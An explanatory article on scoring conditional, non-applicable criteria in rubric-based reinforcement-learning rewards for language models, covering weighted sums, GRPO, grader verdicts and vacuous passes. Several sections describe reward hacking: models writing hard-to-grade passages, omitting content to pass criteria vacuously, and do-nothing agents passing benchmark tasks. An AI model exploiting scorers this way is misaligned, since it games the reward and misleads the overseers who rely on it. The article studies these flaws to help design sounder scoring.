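# Scoring criteria that do not apply in rubric and checklist rewards

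## How a list of criteria becomes a reward, and when a criterion does not apply

Reinforcement learning is a stage in training a language model. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward responses more likely. A short program can compute the reward for a math problem with a known answer or for code that comes with tests. No such program exists for a question about back pain or a request for a condolence letter. For prompts like these, developers increasingly use a rubric, or checklist, which is a list of separate requirements called criteria. A second language model, the grader, marks the response on each criterion, and the weighted sum of the marks becomes the reward.

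Some criteria are conditional. For example, "If the response recommends a medicine, it states the dose limit" applies only to responses that recommend a medicine. For other responses, the designer of the scorer has to decide whether to give the criterion full credit, partial credit or no credit, or to leave it out of the score. Examiners and clinical auditors face the same decision when a question or standard does not fit a case. In language model training, the decision can change which of two responses earns the higher reward, and therefore which one the model is trained towards.

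### The weighted sum

Rubrics grew out of an older practice in which developers gave the grader a general description of the task and asked for one overall score, as Wolfe recounts in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*. Over time, the instructions became more detailed, until many were effectively lists of things to check.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into the training method that later papers commonly take as their point of reference. A strong language model reads a prompt together with a reference answer and writes between 7 and 20 criteria for that prompt alone, each with a label for its importance. The model in training then writes a response. A grader (GPT-4o-mini in their experiments) checks the response against each criterion and returns 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it does not. A formula combines the verdicts:

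$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the response, $k$ the number of criteria, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ the grader's verdict on it. The numerator is the credit the response earned and the denominator is the credit available, so their ratio, the normalized score, usually lies between 0 and 1. The division keeps rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length or weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the same weighted sum, without the division, as the general form of a rubric reward.

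One of the medical prompts in *Rubrics as Rewards* asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria. The two essential criteria require the response to apply the dosing formula and to recommend about 150 milliequivalents. Three are important, including an explanation of why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. One is optional, and one is a "pitfall", a common mistake to avoid. In training, an essential criterion weighs 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and a pitfall 0.9, for a total of 5.3. A response that meets the essential and important criteria and misses the other two earns 4.1 of 5.3, or 0.77.

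Many rubrics contain penalty criteria, or pitfalls, which describe a fault and subtract points when the response commits it. In its published form, the bicarbonate rubric has six positive weights that add up to 22 and a pitfall with a weight of −1. If the scorer divided by the sum of all seven weights, a faultless response would earn 22/21, which is more than full marks. Gunjal and colleagues avoid this in training by rewording each pitfall as something to get right and giving it a positive weight. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the negative weights in the numerator and divides by the sum of the positive weights only. Under either rule, the denominator is the same for every response scored on the same rubric.

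*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that different patterns of verdicts can add up to the same reward under a weighted sum. The training algorithm receives only the total, so if the scorer enters a number for a criterion that did not apply, the algorithm cannot distinguish that number from credit the response earned.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a variant without the formula, in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This variant did best overall. In the version of the paper presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, the best variant improves by up to 31% in relative terms over graders that rate responses directly without a rubric, as measured on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. A grader that gives a single rating still has to handle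 criteria that do not apply, and the developer cannot see how it does so. With the explicit formula, the developer can inspect and change the line of code that handles them.

### What GRPO does with the score

The score then goes to a training algorithm, in this work most often group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the algorithm samples a group of responses, 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, and obtains a reward for each. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation:

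$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result is the response's advantage. Training raises the probability of the words in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, with limits on how far the model can move in one step. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second model of comparable size to estimate the expected reward. Using the group mean removes the need for that model and also makes every reward relative, so a score of 0.7 gives a positive advantage if the other responses to the prompt scored 0.5 and a negative one if they scored 0.9. A scoring rule therefore affects the model through the order of the scores it gives to responses to the same prompt and the gaps between them, and dividing by the standard deviation can then change those gaps.

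### Conditional criteria

A conditional criterion has the form "if A, then B". It requires B only when A, the trigger, holds. There are three possible outcomes: A holds and the response meets the criterion, A holds and the response fails it, or A does not hold and the criterion does not apply. The verdict $c_j$ in the formula, however, has only two values.

Graders often have only two labels as well. The grading template in *RuACT* (2026) requires exactly one of PRESENT and NOT_PRESENT for every criterion, and the scorer applies the weights only afterwards, when it computes the reward. In the template's example, the response "Apples are red" is marked PRESENT for the criterion "Does not mention strawberries". Two labels are enough there because the response meets the criterion by not mentioning strawberries. If the criterion were instead "If the response mentions strawberries, it gives their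 colour", PRESENT would credit the response for something it didn't do, and NOT_PRESENT would fault it for breaking a rule that didn't apply.

A criterion's trigger can depend on the prompt or on the response. Suppose a criterion requires the response to suggest talking to a parent or another trusted adult if the user is a minor. Whether the user is a minor is a fact about the prompt and its context, so the model cannot change it, and the answer is the same for all 16 responses in a GRPO group. This criterion has prompt-fixed applicability. The criterion about the dose limit has response-dependent applicability. If one response to a question about back pain recommends ibuprofen and another does not, the criterion applies only to the first. The model therefore has some control over which requirements it will face, since it can leave the medicine out.

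The distinction also affects where conditional criteria appear. Someone writing a rubric for a single prompt can see whether the user is a minor and, if not, leave out a criterion that applies only to minors. A fixed list used for every prompt has to include that criterion, even though it usually won't apply. Criteria that depend on the response are harder to remove in advance, because nobody knows what the response will recommend until the model has written it.

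Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *AGENTIF*, a benchmark of 707 instructions from 50 real applications in which language models act as agents, with tools to call and long sets of standing instructions. Some conditional requirements depend on the input, such as a rule to respond only if certain keywords appear. Others depend on the model's own output, such as formatting rules that apply only when the response uses Markdown (a simple markup for headings and lists). *AGENTIF* reports that conditional requirements appear in approximately 42.6% of real-world applications and that research on instruction following usually overlooks them.

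A rubric can also contain conditions that are not marked as conditions. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric faults a response for not mentioning the risks of rapid overcorrection "if only the full calculated bicarbonate amount is administered". The wording supports two readings. The "if" may describe when the danger arises, so that every response should mention it, or it may limit when the criterion applies, so that a response recommending the cautious 150 milliequivalents is exempt. A grader with only two labels has to choose one reading, and its verdict does not show which one it chose.

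Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, argue that the plain weighted sum goes wrong even when each verdict is reasonable on its own. Their example is a penalty for omitting a disclaimer about medical uncertainty, which should apply mainly when the response gives clinical advice. A grader that looks only for the disclaimer will correctly report that it is missing from a response that gave no advice, and the sum will subtract the points all the same. The fault then lies in the step that combines the verdicts, and a more accurate grader would not repair it. (Graders also misjudge triggers, which is a separate source of error.)

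### Four scoring choices and one worked example

Once the scorer knows that a criterion does not apply, it can do one of four things:

- Count as passed: the criterion earns full credit and stays in the denominator.
- Drop: the criterion leaves both the numerator and the denominator.
- Neutral value: the criterion stays in the denominator and earns a set credit $c$ between 0 and 1, such as one half.
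- Zero credit: the criterion stays in the denominator and earns nothing, exactly as if the response had failed it.

Dropping a criterion and giving it zero credit differ only in the denominator. In Shan and Shao's undivided sum, the two are equivalent because neither adds to the total. After division they differ, because dropping a criterion also reduces the credit available, so responses to the same prompt can have different denominators.

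Existing systems handle this differently. AGENTIF first checks whether a condition holds and drops the requirement from the evaluation if it does not. Lv and colleagues give zero credit indirectly. They link each conditional criterion to another criterion that expresses its trigger, and multiply the grader's score for the conditional criterion by the estimated probability that the trigger holds. A score of 0.9 with a trigger probability of 0.2 counts as 0.18, and any score counts as zero if the trigger certainly fails. The denominator, which is the sum of the positive weights, does not change. A criterion with a positive weight that does not apply therefore lowers the reward as much as a failure would, while a penalty that does not apply has no effect.

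Their method did better than the plain sum in training. With the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the score on a HealthBench test rose from 56.7 to 62.9. But the method also reduces credit for a criterion when another criterion it builds on is unmet, such as credit for using evidence when the facts are wrong. The comparison changed both things, so the gain cannot be attributed to the treatment of criteria that do not apply.

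A small example shows how much the four choices can differ. A user asks what to do about a sore back after a day of gardening. The rubric has six criteria of equal weight. Four always apply: the response names the likely cause, advises gentle movement, lists the warning signs that call for a doctor, and uses plain language. The other two apply only if the response makes certain recommendations. If it recommends a medicine, it must state the dose limit, and if it recommends an exercise, it must say when to stop.

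Response X is short and meets three of the four unconditional criteria. It recommends neither a medicine nor an exercise, so neither conditional criterion applies. Response Y is longer and also meets three of the four unconditional criteria. It recommends both ibuprofen and a stretch, so both conditional criteria apply. It meets one by giving the daily limit for ibuprofen, but fails the other because it doesn't say when to stop stretching.

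| Treatment of a criterion that does not apply | Response X | Response Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as passed | 5/6 = 0.833 | 4/6 = 0.667 | X |
| Drop | 3/4 = 0.750 | 4/6 = 0.667 | X |
| Neutral value of one half | 4/6 = 0.667 | 4/6 = 0.667 | equal |
| Zero credit | 3/6 = 0.500 | 4/6 = 0.667 | Y |

Y scores 0.667 in every row because all six criteria apply to it. X's score ranges from 0.500 to 0.833, although its text and the grader's verdicts are the same in every row. If X and Y were the only two responses in a GRPO group, training would reinforce X under the first two rules and Y under the last. Under a neutral value of one half, the two would tie and training would favor neither. The rubric does not settle whether X is the better answer. A reader with a sore back might well prefer the response that recommends ibuprofen and a stretch, even with one caution missing.

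## Telling "does not apply" from "not met" and "cannot tell"

The scores for responses X and Y were calculated with prior knowledge of which criteria did not apply. A grader that can only answer "met" or "unmet" cannot report that a criterion does not apply. It will mark X "met" on the dose-limit criterion if it reads the criterion as a logical conditional, and "unmet" if it looks for a dose limit and finds none.

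The first verdict has the same effect as counting the criterion as passed, and the second has the same effect as giving it zero credit. The grader therefore chooses between the two treatments for each criterion, and its choices may be inconsistent. X has two criteria that do not apply, so it can score 0.833, 0.667 or 0.500 depending on the verdict for each. Two responses in one GRPO group could both leave out medicines and get different verdicts, and the training algorithm would treat that as a difference in quality.

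Penalty criteria cause less trouble when their wording includes the condition under which they apply. If the criterion is "The response recommends a medicine without stating the dose limit", the grader can correctly report that the fault is absent from a response that recommends no medicine, and the scorer subtracts nothing. A penalty that names only the omission, such as the missing medical disclaimer that Lv and colleagues discuss, can still lower the score of a response to which it does not apply.

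### Three states

A response that suggests only a warm bath does not trigger the dose-limit criterion, while one that recommends ibuprofen without stating a limit triggers the criterion but does not meet it. In a third case, the grader lacks the evidence to decide. Suppose a response recommends ibuprofen and refers the user to an attached dosing chart, but the grader never received the attachment. The criterion applies, but the grader cannot tell whether it is met. The grader may also be unable to tell whether the criterion applies at all, for example when a response advises "taking something for the pain" without making clear whether that means a medicine.

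An unmet criterion is a shortcoming of the response and should lower its score. When a criterion does not apply, more evidence would not change the verdict, and the designer has to pick one of the four treatments. When the grader cannot tell whether a criterion is met, the first step is to get the missing evidence by supplying the missing file or running the grader again. A criterion that often does not apply may be too narrow for the prompts, while frequent "cannot tell" verdicts suggest a fault in the grading system.

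Keeping "cannot tell" separate from "does not apply" also matters in training. Suppose a response meets three of five criteria and would score 0.60. If the passage for one of the two failed criteria is so garbled that the grader gives up on it, and the scorer drops that criterion as if it did not apply, the score rises to 3/4, or 0.75. A model trained on this reward could learn to write passages that are hard to grade.

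### A third verdict in Autorubric

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present an open-source Python library for grading text with rubrics. For a yes/no criterion, the grader can return MET, UNMET or CANNOT_ASSESS. A criterion with several options, such as a scale from vague to specific, can also include an option marked "not applicable". The paper gives two reasons why a grader might need to abstain: the necessary information is absent, or the criterion does not apply. For scoring, however, the library treats a not-applicable option like CANNOT_ASSESS, so one setting governs both. It has four strategies:

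| Strategy | Effect on a positive criterion | Effect on a penalty criterion |
|---|---|---|
| SKIP (the default) | leaves numerator and denominator | no deduction |
| ZERO | earns nothing, stays in the denominator | no deduction |
| PARTIAL | earns a set share, such as one half | deducts that share, if the score formula applies as written |
| FAIL | earns nothing, stays in the denominator | full deduction |

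SKIP corresponds to dropping the criterion, and PARTIAL to assigning it a neutral value. ZERO and FAIL both give zero credit on positive criteria. They differ only on penalties, where FAIL treats the fault as present. SKIP and ZERO have the same effect on a penalty because the denominator contains only the positive weights.

One of the library's sample rubrics, for a question about the Industrial Revolution, has four positive criteria worth 80 points in total and a 15-point penalty for errors. If an answer meets all four but the grader cannot tell whether it contains errors, it scores 80/80 under SKIP or ZERO and 65/80, or 0.81, under FAIL. Deducting the points is reasonable when evidence is missing, especially if the response should have supplied it. But when a conditional penalty does not apply, FAIL deducts points for a fault the response could not have had. With a single setting, a developer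 cannot choose FAIL for missing evidence and SKIP for criteria that do not apply.

The default prompts merge the two states as well. In version 1.5.3, the grader should use CANNOT_ASSESS only when it cannot decide, for example because an attachment is missing or the text is garbled. The prompt for criteria with several options reserves NA for the same situation and gives the same two examples. A readable answer to which the criterion doesn't apply fits neither description. On a yes/no criterion, the grader would have to fall back on the general instructions, which can support either verdict. UNMET is for cases where the thing described is not present, but a criterion can also be satisfied implicitly, through context. Version 1.5.3 also adds an NA option by default to criteria with several options, so the grader can choose NA on criteria whose author never planned for it. A developer who wants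 NA to mean that the criterion's trigger is absent has to replace the default prompt.

### How often a grader gets it right

Rao and Callison-Burch also report how well a grader recognized a criterion that did not apply. Their dataset, CHARM-100, contains 100 conversations written by a language model, each with one user message and one reply. Every conversation has reference labels on six criteria: satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness, length, factual accuracy and specificity. Only specificity had an N/A option in this test. That option was meant for questions that do not call for concrete recommendations, such as a request for a definition, so the applicability is prompt-fixed. The reference label for specificity is N/A in nine of the 100 conversations.

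The grader, Gemini-3-Flash, answered N/A 16 times. Six of those answers were correct (37.5% precision), and it found six of the nine conversations where N/A was the correct answer (66.7% recall). It agreed with the reference on whether specificity applied in 87 of 100 conversations, but a grader that never answered N/A would have agreed in 91. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.412.

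Subtracting the published confusion table from the label counts shows that five of the ten wrong N/As fell on replies labelled "somewhat vague" and five on replies labelled "moderately specific". None fell on replies labelled "very vague" or "very specific". The grader may sometimes have used N/A to mean "cannot tell" when a reply was hard to place, but ten cases are too few to be sure.

The test is small, so its 95% Wilson intervals are wide, at about 18% to 61% for precision and about 35% to 88% for recall. It covers one grader and one criterion, and its dataset deliberately includes questions on the boundary between N/A and a normal rating. The runs predate version 1.5.3, so that version's prompt wording cannot explain the errors. A second round of annotation on half of the dataset agreed with the reference on every N/A, but there were only three in that half.

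The accuracy figure for specificity does not count the ten wrong N/As, because Rao and Callison-Burch exclude every conversation in which either the grader's label or the reference label is N/A. The grader labelled 32 of the remaining 81 exactly right (39.5%). Wrong N/As can still change the score, because under SKIP the library leaves specificity out whenever the grader answers N/A, correctly or not. Specificity carries 6 of the rubric's 43 points, and a "somewhat vague" reply earns 33% of them. If such a reply earned 0.80 of the credit on the other five criteria, it should score 0.73 overall, and a wrong N/A would raise that to 0.80.

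### What a wrong verdict costs

The cost is easier to see with equal weights. Take a response to which all five criteria apply and which meets three of them. Its correct score is 0.60 under every treatment, because the treatments differ only when something does not apply. Now suppose the grader wrongly marks one of the five as not applicable:

| Treatment | Wrong N/A on an unmet criterion | Wrong N/A on a met criterion |
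|---|---|---|
| Count as passed | 4/5 = 0.80 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Drop | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Neutral value of one half | 3.5/5 = 0.70 | 2.5/5 = 0.50 |
| Zero credit | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/5 = 0.40 |

If the scorer counts the criterion as passed, a wrong N/A can raise a response's score but never lower it, and the reverse is true if the criterion gets zero credit. If the scorer drops the criterion or gives it a neutral value, a wrong N/A can move the score either way.

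If a wrong N/A were equally likely to fall on any of the five criteria, dropping that criterion would have a two in five chance of raising the response's score by 0.15 and a three in five chance of lowering it by 0.10, so the expected score would stay at 0.60. Counting the criterion as passed would raise the expected score by 0.08, giving it a neutral value of one half would lower it by 0.02, and giving it zero credit would lower it by 0.12.

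Graders probably give wrong N/As more often on unmet criteria than on met ones. An unmet criterion can look like one that does not apply, since in both cases the response may say nothing on the subject. If a user is a minor and the response never mentions a trusted adult, a careless grader could take the silence as a sign that the criterion is irrelevant. Every way of scoring N/As except zero credit would then reward the omission. If a wrong N/A raises one response's score to 0.75 in a GRPO group where the others correctly score 0.60, only that response would have a positive advantage.

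The opposite error is to fail to recognize that a criterion does not apply. Suppose one of the five does not apply and the response meets three of the other four. The correct score is 0.80 if the scorer counts the criterion as passed, 0.75 if it drops it, 0.70 if it gives it a neutral value of one half, and 0.60 if it gives it zero credit. If the grader marks the criterion as unmet, the score is 0.60 whichever rule the designer chose, and if it marks it as met, the score is 0.80. A yes/no grader therefore cannot produce 0.75 or 0.70, even if the designer chose one of those rules, because it cannot mark a criterion as not applicable.

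### Deciding applicability first

One remedy is to decide whether a criterion applies before grading it, as AGENTIF's evaluation does. For the dose-limit criterion, the grader would first judge only whether the response recommends a medicine. If it does, the grader would check in a second call whether the response states the dose limit. If not, the scorer would apply its chosen treatment for criteria that do not apply. Each call then needs only two labels, yes and no, unless evidence is missing. The developer can also check the grader's answers about whether criteria apply against human labels, separately from its other verdicts.

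Checking triggers separately requires more calls. Autorubric already uses a separate call for each criterion, so grading 16 responses on the six criteria for the sore back would take 96 calls. Checking two response-dependent triggers would add 32, minus the grading calls that become unnecessary when a trigger is absent. A prompt-fixed trigger needs only one call for the whole group. Using one verdict also ensures that all 16 responses are graded against the same requirements, whereas separate verdicts could excuse some responses and not others.

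Applicability matters most for lists of criteria that developers reuse across many prompts. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) studies such lists, using a judge model to measure whether criteria apply to a given prompt, separately from the quality of the response. Of the six methods it compares for writing criteria, AgentEval, which starts from a description of the task, had the highest applicability, at 0.82, but was not the best at predicting which of two responses people prefer. High applicability alone does not make a rubric good, because a criterion can apply to nearly everything just by being generic.

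Roy and colleagues also check the wording of criteria by having three judge models vote on whether each one has an unambiguous scope, meaning that it is clear when the criterion applies. If a criterion is open to exploitation, a model can propose rewrites, including an "applicability gate", which limits the cases the criterion covers. The rewriting step reduced the share of verified exploits (responses that earned a high score while violating the criterion's intent) from 46.4% to 36.0%, with little change in agreement between judges. Gates were one of seven kinds of edit, so it is unclear how much they contributed. A gate may help a grader notice that a criterion does not apply, but the grader still needs a label to report this.

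A separate step can also go wrong. If the first call misses a recommendation of ibuprofen, the scorer treats the dose-limit criterion as not applicable, with the consequences shown in the table above.

### When there is no verdict at all

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has explicit rules for when the grader returns nothing usable. Inspect scores whole test items, called samples, rather than criteria within a rubric, but both kinds of scoring require a decision about whether to count ungraded items in the denominator.

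UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* treats unreadable output differently depending on which model produced it. If the model under test does not follow the required answer format, the built-in scorers that extract answers mark the sample incorrect, and it stays in the denominator. If the software cannot extract a verdict from a built-in grader model's output, the sample is unscored. Inspect stores unscored results as NaN ("not a number"), leaves them out of the averages and reports how many there were. The model under test therefore gains nothing by producing unreadable answers and loses no points when the grader fails.

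In the policy's worked example, a run has four samples: one correct, one incorrect, one that hits an error during scoring and one with an unreadable grader verdict. If the run continues after the error, Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2 because only the first two samples count. It also reports two scored samples and one unscored, and records the error separately. Without those counts, a reader could not tell this result apart from one correct answer in a run of two.

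The counts can still miss unscored runs when Inspect runs a sample several times (it calls each run an epoch). By default, Inspect averages a sample's epochs before it counts unscored samples. A sample with one correct epoch and one unscored epoch therefore scores 1.0 and is not counted as unscored in the summary, although the record of the unscored epoch remains.

Inspect also allows a scorer to return no score entry, an option the policy mentions alongside samples outside a scorer's scope. A sample with no entry does not add to the unscored count. A developer can therefore record "does not apply" and "cannot tell" differently, even though neither affects the average. A rubric scorer could do the same for each criterion by storing the two verdicts under separate labels before computing the reward. It could then drop criteria whose trigger is absent and rerun the grader on any it could not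 assess.

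## Counting the criterion as passed

When a grader reports that a criterion does not apply, the scorer can count the criterion as passed. The argument for this is that logicians read "if A, then B" as a material conditional, which is false only when A is true and B is false. If A is false, the conditional is true whatever B is, or "vacuously true". For example, a response that recommends no medicine does not break the rule "if the response recommends a medicine, it must state the dose limit".

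The treatment also makes the score independent of wording. "If the response recommends a medicine, it states the dose limit" is logically equivalent to "The response does not recommend a medicine without stating the dose limit". A response that suggests only a warm bath meets the second wording and would earn full credit. Of the four treatments, only counting the criterion as passed gives the response the same credit under the first.

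Suppose a response meets S of the A criteria that apply, and another N criteria do not apply. With equal weights, the score is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{S + N}{A + N}$$

This gives (3 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.833, for response X and (4 + 0)/(6 + 0), or 0.667, for response Y. If the weights differ, sums of weights replace the counts.

Two of X's five points come from criteria it never triggered. Even if Y had given both cautions, it would only have tied with X at 5/6. Under this treatment, triggering a criterion can lower a response's score but never raise it. X broke no rule, as the logical argument shows, but it does not follow that X deserves as much credit as a response that recommended something and followed the rule.

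### A higher floor and a narrower range

If T is the total number of criteria, A + N, the formula can be rewritten as:

$$\text{score} = \frac{N}{T} + \frac{A}{T} \cdot \frac{S}{A}$$

S/A is the score on the criteria that apply. An empty answer that meets none of them still earns N/T. In the sore-back rubric, an empty answer recommends neither a medicine nor an exercise, so it earns 2/6, or 0.333.

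The effect is larger for a long, fixed list. If 12 of 20 criteria do not apply to a prompt, an empty answer scores 0.60. A response that meets two of the other eight scores 14/20, or 0.70, and one that meets six scores 18/20, or 0.90. On the applicable criteria alone they would score 0.25 and 0.75, so counting the other 12 as passed shrinks the gap between them from 0.50 to 0.20. A developer who kept every response that scored at least 0.60 would keep the empty answers. Prompts to which fewer criteria apply would also look easier than they are.

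Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report scores that show both effects, although their example involves penalties rather than conditional criteria. They scored a small open model on HealthBench before and after medical training, first as usual, then with credit for every fault the model avoided. The credit raised the untrained model's score from 0.212 to 0.474 and the trained model's from 0.308 to 0.539. This shrank the gain from training from 0.096 to 0.065, although the responses and verdicts were the same. These figures fit the formula if penalties make up about a third of all points, in which case a response with no merits and no faults would score about 0.33.

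### All-or-nothing scores

Some scorers give a reward of 1 only if every criterion holds and 0 otherwise, like the all-or-none measures of clinical audit. For these scorers, counting an inapplicable criterion as passed almost always gives the same result as dropping it. Full marks require S + N = A + N in the first case and S/A = 1 in the second, and both mean that S equals A. X misses one of the four criteria that apply to it, so it gets 0 either way, and it would get 1 either way if it met that criterion. If inapplicable criteria got zero credit or a neutral value below 1 instead, X could get a reward of 1 only by recommending both a medicine and an exercise.

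The exception is when no criterion applies (A = 0). Counting every criterion as passed then gives a reward of 1, while dropping them all leaves 0/0, so the designer has to supply a value. A can be 0 when every criterion is a conditional rule. For example, an agent may be required to ask before deleting a file and to confirm the address before sending an email. An agent that does nothing triggers neither rule and earns the full reward if both are counted as passed.

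### Criteria that silence can meet

An empty answer can also meet some criteria that are not conditional. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish presence-based criteria, which reward a response for containing something (such as "Lists at least three symptoms"), from absence-based criteria, which penalize errors or forbidden content (such as "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria"). An empty answer meets absence-based criteria, so if a rubric contains M of them, it earns (N + M)/T rather than N/T.

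Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts in RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics, to see how common each type is. They did the same for HealthBench. The table shows each category's share of the total weight.

| What the criterion checks | RubricHub | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of facts (topics, lists, specific claims) | 70.6% | 48.9% |
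| Presence of safety advice or disclaimers | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Presence of a style or manner of communication | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| Absence of false statements | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Absence of other unwanted content | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| Uncategorized | 1.1% | 1.4% |

Presence-based criteria carry 90.2% of the weight in RubricHub and 76.1% in HealthBench, while absence-based criteria carry 8.6% and 22.5%. On RubricHub prompts, the model earned 27.6% of the presence-based weight before training and 42.5% after. Its share of the absence-based weight fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

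In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) cite the same RubricHub shares and also find that rewards for covering the rubric make models worse at meeting absence-based criteria. As one alternative to their own method, they test giving those criteria more weight. This increases the penalty for errors but also raises the score of an empty answer.

The classification has no category for conditional criteria. The dose-limit criterion would probably count as a specific claim, and so as presence-based, because it mentions something the response should state. But if the scorer counts it as passed when the response mentions no medicine, an empty response passes too. The 8.6% figure may therefore understate the share of RubricHub's weight that an empty response could receive.

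Grading prompts can leave the same gap. In the prompt from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a prohibition counts as satisfied only when the forbidden thing is absent, but no rule covers a criterion whose trigger is absent.

An agent can pass some benchmark tasks by doing nothing. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, scores an agent by the final state of a database and, on some tasks, by whether its replies contain required text. In one airline task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking and refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. The requirement to look up the booking applies here, but the scorer checks only for changes that should not have happened. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports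 that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) puts the retail figure at 4.3% (5 of 115 tasks).

A benchmark can show such passes by reporting them separately. *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday computer tasks, reports safety failures both for all runs and for only those that left files behind. In four of its configurations, between 10.2% and 18.9% of runs left no files. A low failure rate across all runs could be partly due to runs that produced nothing to check.

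### Vacuous passes in hardware verification

Engineers who verify computer chips met this problem long before anyone trained a language model on rubrics. They use model checking, in which a program examines every possible run of a design to see whether a specification always holds. If the specification fails, the program produces a counterexample for the engineer to study, but if it holds, most model checkers give no further information. *How Vacuous is Vacuous?* gives the example of a specification that an acknowledgment must follow every request, which a design satisfies if it never sends a request.

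In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001), Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh developed a way to detect vacuous passes automatically. They reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's surroundings. But Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that later studies found vacuous passes that the engineers did not consider a problem.

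The precedent applies only partly to rubrics. An engineer who specifies how a chip should answer requests expects requests to occur, so their absence is suspicious. Someone who writes a dose-limit criterion may have no view on whether the response should recommend a medicine, so a vacuous pass on that criterion is a reason to look at the response but doesn't show that anything is wrong.

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) applies vacuity detection to reinforcement learning. Its running example is a grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. If the agent visits a square labelled "act", it must later visit one labelled "reset". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves and earn the same reward. One visits "act" and then "reset", while the other never visits "act". Both satisfy the specification, so neither the reward nor the success rate distinguishes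 them.

To tell them apart, Bacchiani asks whether each successful path would still satisfy the specification if "reset" were impossible. The path that avoids "act" would, so it satisfied the reset rule without needing "reset", while the path that visits both squares would not. His conditional vacuity score is the share of successful runs that satisfied the rule without needing "reset". It is 1 for an agent that always avoids "act" and 0 for one that always visits both squares.

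A developer could compute a similar figure for a rubric. Suppose 12 of 16 responses pass the dose-limit criterion and nine of those 12 recommend no medicine. The vacuity score is then 9/12, or 0.75. If the score and the pass rate both rose during training, the model would be passing more often by leaving medicines out, and the developer could not tell this from the reward alone.

A high vacuity score can also result from the task rather than the model's response. Bacchiani therefore calculates an "environmental floor", the lowest vacuity that any sufficiently successful agent could achieve. If a criterion applies only to minors and the user is an adult, every pass is vacuous whatever the model writes, so the floor is 1. For the dose-limit criterion, a response could recommend ibuprofen and state the limit, so the floor is 0 and a high score results from what the model wrote.

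In some tasks, a vacuous pass is always a fault, and the scorer can withhold the reward. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write formal specifications for programs, which a verifier checks. A model could write "requires false", a precondition that no input can meet. The verifier would accept this specification even though it guarantees nothing. It could then score higher than a serious attempt that fails verification, so SpecRL gives it a reward of 0. The same rule would be too harsh for the sore-back question, where leaving out medicines can be good advice.

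An evaluator that interacts with an agent can also create the trigger, which a grader that receives one finished response to a fixed prompt cannot do. The judge in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) sets up situations for the agent and records whether each criterion's trigger, or a close equivalent, occurred. A conversation on a related theme does not count. If the trigger occurs but the agent's response is missing or ambiguous, the judge records insufficient evidence. An agent therefore cannot pass a conditional criterion because the situation never came up.

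### Vacuous Credit is a grading error

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses a similar name, "Vacuous Credit", for a different problem, in which a grader credits a response for information or an action that the criterion requires but the response does not contain. In the paper's example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

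This is a grading error on a criterion that did apply. The response should have asked for the patient's location and didn't, so the correct verdict was "unmet". By contrast, X's pass on the dose-limit criterion is correct under the logical reading, and a more accurate grader would also give it.

Fan and Yoon measured the error with a deletion test. They took 1,000 responses that the grader had judged correct during training and used GPT-5.5 to make two edited versions of each. In one version, GPT-5.5 removed everything needed to meet a chosen criterion but kept the generic statements. In the other, the control, it removed generic statements and kept the required content. Two graders then scored the original and edited responses. The table shows how often a grader that credited a criterion in the original response still credited it after the edit.

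| Grader | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

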